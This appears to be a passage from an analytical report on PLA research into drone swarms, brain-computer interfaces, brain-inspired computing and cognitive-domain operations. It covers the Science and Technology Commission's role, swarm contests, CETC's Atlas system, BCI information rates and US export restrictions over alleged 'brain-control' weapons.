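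The argument about cost depends on how the defender responds. A microwave weapon that disables many drones at once could remove much of the advantage. Small drones also can't carry much or fly very far. Chinese researchers follow foreign work on microwave and other directed-energy weapons, according to *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study by the American research organisation CNA. China is also developing such defences. In January 2026 the state arms company NORINCO published some specifications of the Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon.

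The PLA has paid close attention to American swarm programmes as well. According to an analysis in Breaking Defense (2021), papers and textbooks from China's defence universities discuss how to counter two named programmes, LOCUST and Gremlins. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists American projects first among foreign ones, starting with Perdix.

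The PLA was partly following the Americans, which fits awkwardly with the idea of "overtaking on the bend" that Kania also cites in *Swarms at War*. She answers that China could use the technology differently, with more emphasis on attacking expensive American ships and aircraft. In 2017 she thought there was too little information to compare the two countries' progress.

### Who pays for swarm research

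In 2017 Kania mentioned the Science and Technology Commission's role in swarm research only in an endnote, where she wrote that the commission and the Equipment Development Department "may also undertake leading roles". Her article contains much better evidence for the department's role. In August 2016 the department published guidelines for research under the five-year plan that included "bee swarm" drones. The department wanted self-organising networks, ways for the drones to determine their positions, and protection against jamming.

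The military's fund for key defence laboratories was also supporting projects including one at the China Aerospace Radio and Electronics Research Institute that used deep learning to plan tasks for unmanned swarms, and another at Beihang University on cooperation between manned and unmanned aircraft.

The best evidence of the Science and Technology Commission's interest is an expert group on intelligent unmanned systems, which a Chinese newspaper reported in October 2016. Kania places the group at the CMC level and doesn't say which office runs it, but the Science and Technology Commission is the CMC body that uses such panels. Members reportedly visited a new test area for self-driving cars that the military also planned to use for unmanned combat vehicles. Kania suggests that the group could set goals and deal with universities and industry, but does not report that it paid for any research.

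Much of the work took place in companies and universities. Kania used patents and publications to identify swarm research at CETC, the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation and at least five universities. Some of these institutions had support from other parts of the military. For example, naval, army and Rocket Force organisations backed a research institute that a Beijing university and a private company founded in late 2016 to work on robotics, unmanned systems and military brain science.

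Later evidence comes mostly from contests. In 2018 the air force's research academy and CETC's electronics academy began a swarm competition called "Unmanned Dominance" (无人争锋). They held the first round at a CETC industrial park in Hebei province and the second in Xi'an. Winning technologies were to receive priority in the air force's early-stage equipment research, according to Marcus Clay's *The PLA's AI Competitions* (The Diplomat, 2020). The army's own contests included a category for swarms that combine ground and air vehicles.

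Unusually, CETC helped run the air force contest while also being the leading supplier in the field. In October 2020 the contest's social media account promoted a new CETC system as China's first operational drone swarm. Clay thinks some of the system's technology may have come from the contest, but could not confirm it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University later examined 14 contests in PLA notices from 2023 and 2024, and 18 more from Chinese media. The hosts it names include the CMC's training department, the National University of Defense Technology, the Joint Logistics Support Force and an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences. The Science and Technology Commission is not among them, but it may still have had a role, since the list is incomplete and some notices identify the host only by phrases such as "a certain Army unit".

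The notices also point to technical weaknesses. According to one from 2023, systems for countering swarms had little autonomy, struggled with several targets at once and reacted too slowly. Another contest that year, "Game of Huashan", asked teams to program small swarms for interception and encirclement. The organisers gave the algorithms the real-time positions of their targets, so the contest tested coordination but not the hard problem of finding and recognising a target.

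The 2026 rules of a national youth contest for school students include an event in which ground vehicles detect and intercept a drone swarm. The political bureau of the CMC's defence mobilisation department helps guide the contest, alongside civilian and Party offices.

The Science and Technology Commission probably consults specialists in unmanned systems, judging by one later piece of evidence. The staff page of the unmanned systems research centre at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an lists a weapons designer who sits on an expert panel of the military's rapid response group for Shaanxi province, and a rapid response group also manages the commission's Special Innovation Zone. However, the page names no swarm project that the commission has funded. Purchases by the armed services are much better documented. Between April and December 2020, more than one in 20 of the public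 contracts awarded by the PLA's main branches concerned AI or "intelligent" equipment, according to Breaking Defense.

### Vehicle-launched swarms and the Atlas system

The system promoted in October 2020 launched its drones from vehicles. CETC's electronics academy had tested it that September, firing loitering munitions from a box of tubes on a light military vehicle and releasing them from helicopters, according to The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm*. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it. Janes (2020) reported that the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* expected the vehicle-launched system to enter PLA service soon.

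A newer launch vehicle, Swarm-2, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. On 25 March 2026, state television showed it in use as part of a system called Atlas, which also includes a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launcher carries CETC's logo and holds 48 drones, and one command vehicle can control up to 96, according to UNITED24 Media's *China Tests Drone Swarm System Capable of 100 UAVs*. The broadcaster's international service, CCTV+, distributed a 79-second version of the footage, *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), and presented it as proof of precision strike.

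The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) attributes to a company the claim that one person can control 96 drones. If the claim is true, the operator must be choosing tasks for the group, because nobody could steer 96 aircraft individually.

In December 2017 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology flew about two dozen drones on a simulated reconnaissance mission, according to The War Zone's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones*. In January 2026 state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in a test by the university, and that the drones switched between reconnaissance, diversion and strike, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026).

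In September 2026 CETC's own Intelligent Technology Research Institute warned in an article that a swarm of hundreds of drones may fly impressively but may not be effective in combat. It proposed judging a swarm by how well it survives, senses its surroundings, plans, carries out its mission and learns. Liang (2026) summarised the article for the state newspaper Global Times in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*.

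CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature and says they can recover from losses, broken links and electromagnetic interference. It is less satisfied with swarms of different vehicles, especially when an enemy is disrupting communications. It also wants better detection of small targets against cluttered backgrounds, and says researchers are still exploring how a swarm should adapt its tactics to an opponent. It sees duplicated projects and too much attention to publicity across the industry.

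CETC has a commercial interest in calling its main product mature, so its account of the weaknesses is more convincing than its praise. Its criticism is self-interested too, since it recommends common standards and more central planning, which would probably suit a large state company better than its smaller competitors. But CETC also asks for more realistic exercises to speed up combat readiness, which suggests that testing so far has not been enough.

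At a Politburo study session on 30 July that year, Xi Jinping had also called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for rigorous testing under combat conditions, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The published summary doesn't mention swarms or the Science and Technology Commission. The lecturer at the session came from the CMC's strategic planning office.

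It is less clear whether the PLA has put vehicle-launched swarms into regular service. *Ordnance Technology* expected this in 2020, but there is no known announcement of a PLA unit receiving Atlas. The PLA often keeps such matters secret, so a unit could have the system. The clearest reported use outside a test or display was civilian, in July 2026, when Chinese meteorologists used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall.

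No public report describes the PLA using a swarm in combat. The PLA may be trying to learn from Russia's experience instead. In July 2026 The Economist reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence, that Chinese soldiers had trained at a Russian military complex near Volgograd. The training reportedly included unmanned warfare. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the PLA could apply the lessons in an invasion of Taiwan (*China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026*, 2026).

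## Brain science, human-machine intelligence and cognitive conflict

In 2014 Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology published a book on "mental dominance" (制脑权). The Chinese term follows the pattern of older military terms for control of the sea and the air. A side with mental dominance would shape how its enemy perceives, reasons and decides, and might win without a battle. Zeng and Shi wrote mainly about the media and the internet, but other PLA writers soon applied the term to brain science.

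In October 2017 Liu Guozhi, then the commission's director, said of AI that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence". Kania quotes the remark in *Minds at War* (2020), her study of how the PLA hopes to use brain science and biotechnology.

Hybrid intelligence can mean either a system in which a person works with a machine or an AI program built on models of human thinking (Zheng Nanning and colleagues, 2017). The national AI plan of July 2017 had already made hybrid intelligence a priority. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), Hannas and Chang count 27 uses of the word "brain" in the plan. Liu was therefore repeating national policy as much as setting a direction for the military.

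His forecast holds only if people keep contributing something that machines lack. In chess, teams of people and programs could once beat programs alone, but the programs are now so strong that human help adds little. War is less orderly than chess, and many PLA writers want people to keep control of strategic decisions even if machines could make them faster.

### Four headings and a translation problem

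An article in *PLA Daily* in October 2016 divided the military uses of brain science under four headings:

- Imitating the brain (仿脑) means building chips and algorithms that work like nervous systems.
- Brain control (脑控) means operating a machine with signals from the brain.
- Enhancing the brain (超脑) means improving the abilities of one's own troops, for example with magnetic stimulation or the drug modafinil.
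- Controlling the brain (控脑) means interfering with the thinking of other people.

The terms 脑控 and 控脑 contain the same two characters in opposite order, and both can be translated into English as "brain control". So can 制脑权, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) points out in *Cognitive Domain Operations*. An English report of Chinese "brain control" may therefore refer to a pilot steering a drone, a weapon that confuses the enemy or a propaganda campaign.

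### Influence through media

Most PLA writing on the "cognitive domain" concerns propaganda and deception, neither of which requires attaching a device to a person's head. In a 2014 interview Zeng listed four tactics: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing how elites think, and undermining national symbols.

PLA writers took the term from a 2001 US Defense Department report. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, they at first applied it to commanders' decisions in wartime. After the Arab Spring, they worried that the United States could use social media to turn the Chinese public against the Communist Party. Later they proposed using the same methods against foreign populations.

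In 2018 engineers at Base 311, the PLA's main psychological warfare unit, complained that it had done "little research" on technology for operations on the major social networks. A June 2019 article with authors from the same base proposed replacing the people who run false accounts with AI software that would write posts and choose when to publish them. Taiwanese security officials, speaking anonymously, blamed the PLA for interference in the island's November 2018 elections. Some researchers thought Party departments or private contractors might also have taken part.

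The aims of these operations predate the technology. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) places the operations in the tradition of the "three warfares" (psychological, public opinion and legal) that the PLA developed in the mid-2000s. RAND's *Total War on Taipei* (undated) describes a Chinese concept for breaking a large city's will to fight. The concept is not yet doctrine, but Chinese writers have set it out in detail. The study relates it to cognitive domain operations, on which it says details "remain sparse".

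"Cognitive modelling" could connect this work to brain science. It uses psychology, neuroscience and AI to predict how a particular target will respond to a message. Landoni describes the PLA's interest in it in *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*, a July 2026 paper for the Italian institute T.wai, and also reports RAND's view that China's abilities in this field are uncertain and perhaps limited.

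### What the commission supports

Kania's evidence for the commission's role is more direct in brain science than in quantum technology or swarms, but much of it is hard to check. She reports that the commission has been funding a programme on biology and interdisciplinary technology, with projects on military brain science, human enhancement, new materials and biomimetic systems, which copy designs found in living things. Her note on this claim cites no document, though it describes an expert group that appears to guide the projects. She offers further details about the commission's expert groups on human-machine fusion and biotechnology only on request.

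She also describes a commission expert group on psychological warfare and cognitive technology, to which Zhou Jin, a brain scientist at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, has contributed. For this she cites a May 2019 academic lecture series by title and date but gives no link, so a reader might not find the announcement.

Kania reports commission funding for research on human-machine interaction at Tsinghua University in Beijing. This is the easiest item to check because her note links to a June 2018 Ministry of Education press conference on the government's website. She doesn't give the amount or describe the experiments.

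Kania writes that the commission "appears" to have launched a military brain science project alongside the civilian China Brain Project. Nobody has officially announced the military project, but she considers the available references "robust indications" that it exists. According to Kania, Wu Shengxi, a neuroscientist at the Fourth Military Medical University, takes part in both projects. His involvement suggests some contact between them, though a scientist can work on both without the funders coordinating.

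### From scalp recordings to commands

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. The simplest kind uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages of a few tens of microvolts. Each electrode records many thousands of nerve cells at once, and the skull blurs their signals.

In one common brain-computer interface design, a screen shows four squares that flicker at different rates, each standing for a command. The visual part of the brain produces a rhythm that matches the square the user is watching. A computer amplifies the recorded brain signals, filters out blinks and muscle activity, measures the four rhythms and selects the command with the best match. Because brain signals differ between people and change over time, engineers often train the software on recordings for which they know the user's choice.

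Researchers measure the speed of such a system with a standard formula, where N is the number of choices and P is the share of correct selections:

bits per selection = log₂ N + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so an error-free choice among four gives 2 bits. The other terms subtract the information lost to errors. The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want each command and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong commands.

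With four choices and 90% accuracy, each selection carries 2 − 0.137 − 0.491, or about 1.37 bits. At one selection every two seconds, that is about 41 bits a minute. A thumb on a four-way switch could make two selections a second almost without error, which is about 240 bits a minute.

### Thought-steered drones and "brain networking"

PLA researchers have demonstrated brain control of machines for years. A team at the National University of Defense Technology has used EEG to operate a robot, a vehicle and a computer. Science and Technology Daily (2016) reported that the PLA's Information Engineering University had used brain signals to steer a drone and a robot. It also reported that a thought-steered drone in an American contest that year flew 9 metres. Neither the newspaper nor Kania gives the speed or accuracy of the Chinese systems.

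Suppose the four commands in the example are left, right, forward and stop. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel 20 metres between commands, and the chance of ten correct commands in a row would be about 35%. The user could confirm each command by selecting it twice. If errors are random, about one accepted command in 250 would then be wrong. However, each command would take at least four seconds, and almost a fifth of the time the two selections would differ and the user would have to repeat them.

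This kind of interface is therefore suited to choosing a task, such as "go to the next point" or "land", while an autopilot does the flying. It could help a soldier whose hands are full or injured. It is poorly suited to the brain-controlled "automatic sniper rifles" that the city of Tianjin included in a 2018 plan for military-civil fusion, because a wrong selection could kill someone.

In 2015 a team that included Tsinghua researchers built a better system, which reached about 300 bits a minute with EEG, but users had to keep their eyes on a screen of flickering characters. This limits its military use, because a soldier who can do that can usually press a button instead.

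PLA writers have also proposed "brain networking" (脑联网), in which commanders and their units would exchange information through linked brain-computer interfaces. Wu Haitao of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences says the technology is "far from mature" but expects that it will "inevitably" surpass current information technology. Kania cites an experiment at Zhejiang University in which a person wearing a brain-computer interface guided a rat through a maze using electrodes in the rat's brain.

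A few simple signals are enough to steer a rat, but an eight-digit map reference contains about 27 bits. The four-choice interface would need about 39 seconds to send it. Even the faster laboratory system would need about five seconds, similar to the time a radio operator takes to read eight digits aloud, and radio doesn't require the listener to have electrodes. Brain networking would become useful only if interfaces could carry far more information in both directions.

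Implanted electrodes are the clearest way to reach higher speeds because they record closer to the nerve cells, but they require surgery. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that an implant called Beinao-1 could help patients who had lost the ability to speak. A civilian institute in Beijing developed the implant with a company set up by the city government. The Academy of Military Medical Sciences has also worked with implants in macaque monkeys.

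The military connection is closer at Qiyuan Lab in Beijing, which Major General Liao Xiangke heads. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* (2025) reports that since 2023 the lab has advertised for specialists in brain-computer interfaces and brain imaging, and for a supervisor for an animal-testing facility. But Liao described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as the lab's main focus. The article does not mention the commission.

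The uses closest to daily military life are more modest. In November 2026 the Air Force Medical University, as Wu Shengxi's university is now called, held a conference on aerospace medicine in Xi'an. Yang Liu of the university said that pilots train with breathing exercises and biofeedback before missions, and that a weak current through the skull can relieve mental fatigue between or after flights. Another system tracks pilots' eyes and physiological signals to measure their attention and stress. None of these methods lets a pilot fly an aircraft by thought. Global Times' *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026) gives neither trial results nor the number of pilots who use the methods.

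### Brain-inspired computing and the Tianjic chip

Engineers "imitate the brain" by using ideas from neuroscience to design chips and algorithms, often to try to save energy. This needs no connection to a living person. Each unit in an ordinary artificial neural network calculates a number at every step, whereas a unit in a "spiking" network adds up its inputs and sends a pulse only when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and each input adds 0.4, the unit sends nothing for two steps, sends a pulse at the third and starts again. When little changes in front of a camera, few units send pulses and the chip can use less power. Many designs also keep memory next to the processing circuits, because moving data between them takes energy.

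The Tianjic chip, which Shi Luping's group at Tsinghua presented in 2019, can run both kinds of network. The group used it to control a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, avoided obstacles, followed a person and obeyed spoken commands. The demonstration was useful because the bicycle, like a drone, had to do several things at once on limited battery power. The designers also presented the chip as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but the bicycle demonstration is weak evidence for that.

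Chinese brain-inspired computers have since grown from about 40,000 artificial neurons in Tianjic to more than two billion in Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University presented in August 2025. Neuron count is a poor guide to what a machine can do, however. In a survey reported by Hannas and Chang, 74% of Chinese AI scientists thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. Since then, the greatest advances have come from large models running on conventional chips. Brain-inspired chips remain promising mainly where power is scarce, which could include drones and remote sensors. Kania does not connect the commission's Tsinghua grant with Tianjic.

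### The civilian China Brain Project

The China Brain Project is a national programme planned for 2016 to 2030. Its designers described it as "one body, two wings", according to Zhejiang Online (2016). The body is research into how the brain produces thought, and the wings are treating brain disease and developing brain-inspired technology.

*脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), the guide for applicants to a call for proposals, lists 59 research directions with a budget of 3.148 billion yuan (about $490 million). Fifteen directions are for young scientists. Of the other 44, 22 concern basic questions such as memory, sleep and emotion, and seven concern diseases and disorders such as dementia and depression. Ten cover brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces, and the rest cover child development and research tools.

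The technical targets show how far the organisers thought the field had to go. For one research direction, meant to help stroke patients recover, the target was an interface tested in primates that would detect the intended direction of movement to within 15 degrees in 80% of cases. If this means choosing among 24 directions, the formula gives about 3 bits per selection, roughly twice the figure in the four-choice example. For another research direction, the target was spiking networks that would use less power than conventional ones and lose no more than 2% in performance on at least two kinds of task.

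Some of this work has obvious military uses. One direction called for groups of unmanned vehicles, fitted with brain-inspired chips, that could cooperate and compete against opponents. But none of the ten technology directions names a military user. Forces News' *China's Brain Project aims to turn science fiction into a reality* presents the whole project as an attempt to make "smarter soldiers", which does not match the call well.

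PLA researchers follow foreign programmes just as closely. Zu and colleagues (2023), most of them at the Academy of Military Sciences, describe an international race in brain technology in which the United States keeps the lead. *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a RAND study by Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, examines the US military's possible uses of the same technology.

### He Fuchu and biotechnology

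Brain science is part of a wider military interest in biology, and the commission's programme treats the two together. The best-known advocate of military biology is Major General He Fuchu, a genomics researcher who led the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. In 2015 he called biotechnology one of the new "strategic commanding heights" of military competition. Kania writes that General He joined the commission in 2016 and may have helped guide its biology research. In 2017 he became a vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences.

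That year the PLA's National Defense University added a section on biology as a field of military struggle to its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. Kania finds parts of this literature troubling, but thinks the theories are unlikely to be official doctrine. She describes gene editing to improve soldiers' performance as a more distant possibility. He Fuchu's membership gave biotechnology a strong advocate inside the commission, but it does not show which projects the commission approved.

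### The alarm over "brain-control weapons"

On 17 December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. The rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), accused them of using biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". Exporters would need a licence to supply them with any item covered by the department's export rules, and officials would normally refuse to grant one.

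The rule does not describe a weapon or present evidence of one. Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* noted that the department did not elaborate. Officials may have had secret information, but they did not have to show that a weapon existed. The legal test required only reasonable cause to believe that an organisation was involved in activities against American interests, or posed a significant risk of becoming involved.

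It is also unclear what the United States meant by "brain-control". A senior American official mentioned gene editing, human performance enhancement and brain-machine interfaces, according to a press digest by the Indian research group CCAS. These could improve a country's own soldiers or let them operate machines, but none is a way to control an enemy's mind. He Fuchu, however, had predicted "a new brain-control weaponry" that would interfere with people's consciousness. The American wording may come from his forecast, since he had led the academy on the list.

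Some Western writers go much further. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, on the US Marine Corps University website, describes "NeuroStrike" attacks on the brain as part of China's strategy against Taiwan. PLA researchers have certainly discussed the idea. A 2018 article from the National University of Defense Technology proposed using light and microwaves to cause confusion or even hallucinations.

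Evidence that the PLA has such a weapon is much weaker. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggested in 2019 that China might already be using some of these technologies, and cited American complaints about lasers aimed at pilots near the Chinese base in Djibouti. Dazzling a pilot with a laser is dangerous, but it affects the eyes rather than the brain. He also mentioned unexplained illnesses among American consulate staff in Guangzhou in 2018, while noting that nobody had blamed a particular country.

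Kania wrote in 2020 that the feasibility of some of the PLA's ideas "remains to be seen". Landoni finds that research on the brain as a military target, once marginal, has since become more central to PLA thinking, and that more institutions and public money now support it. He still warns against treating speculative concepts as operational capabilities, and he describes no working weapon of this kind.
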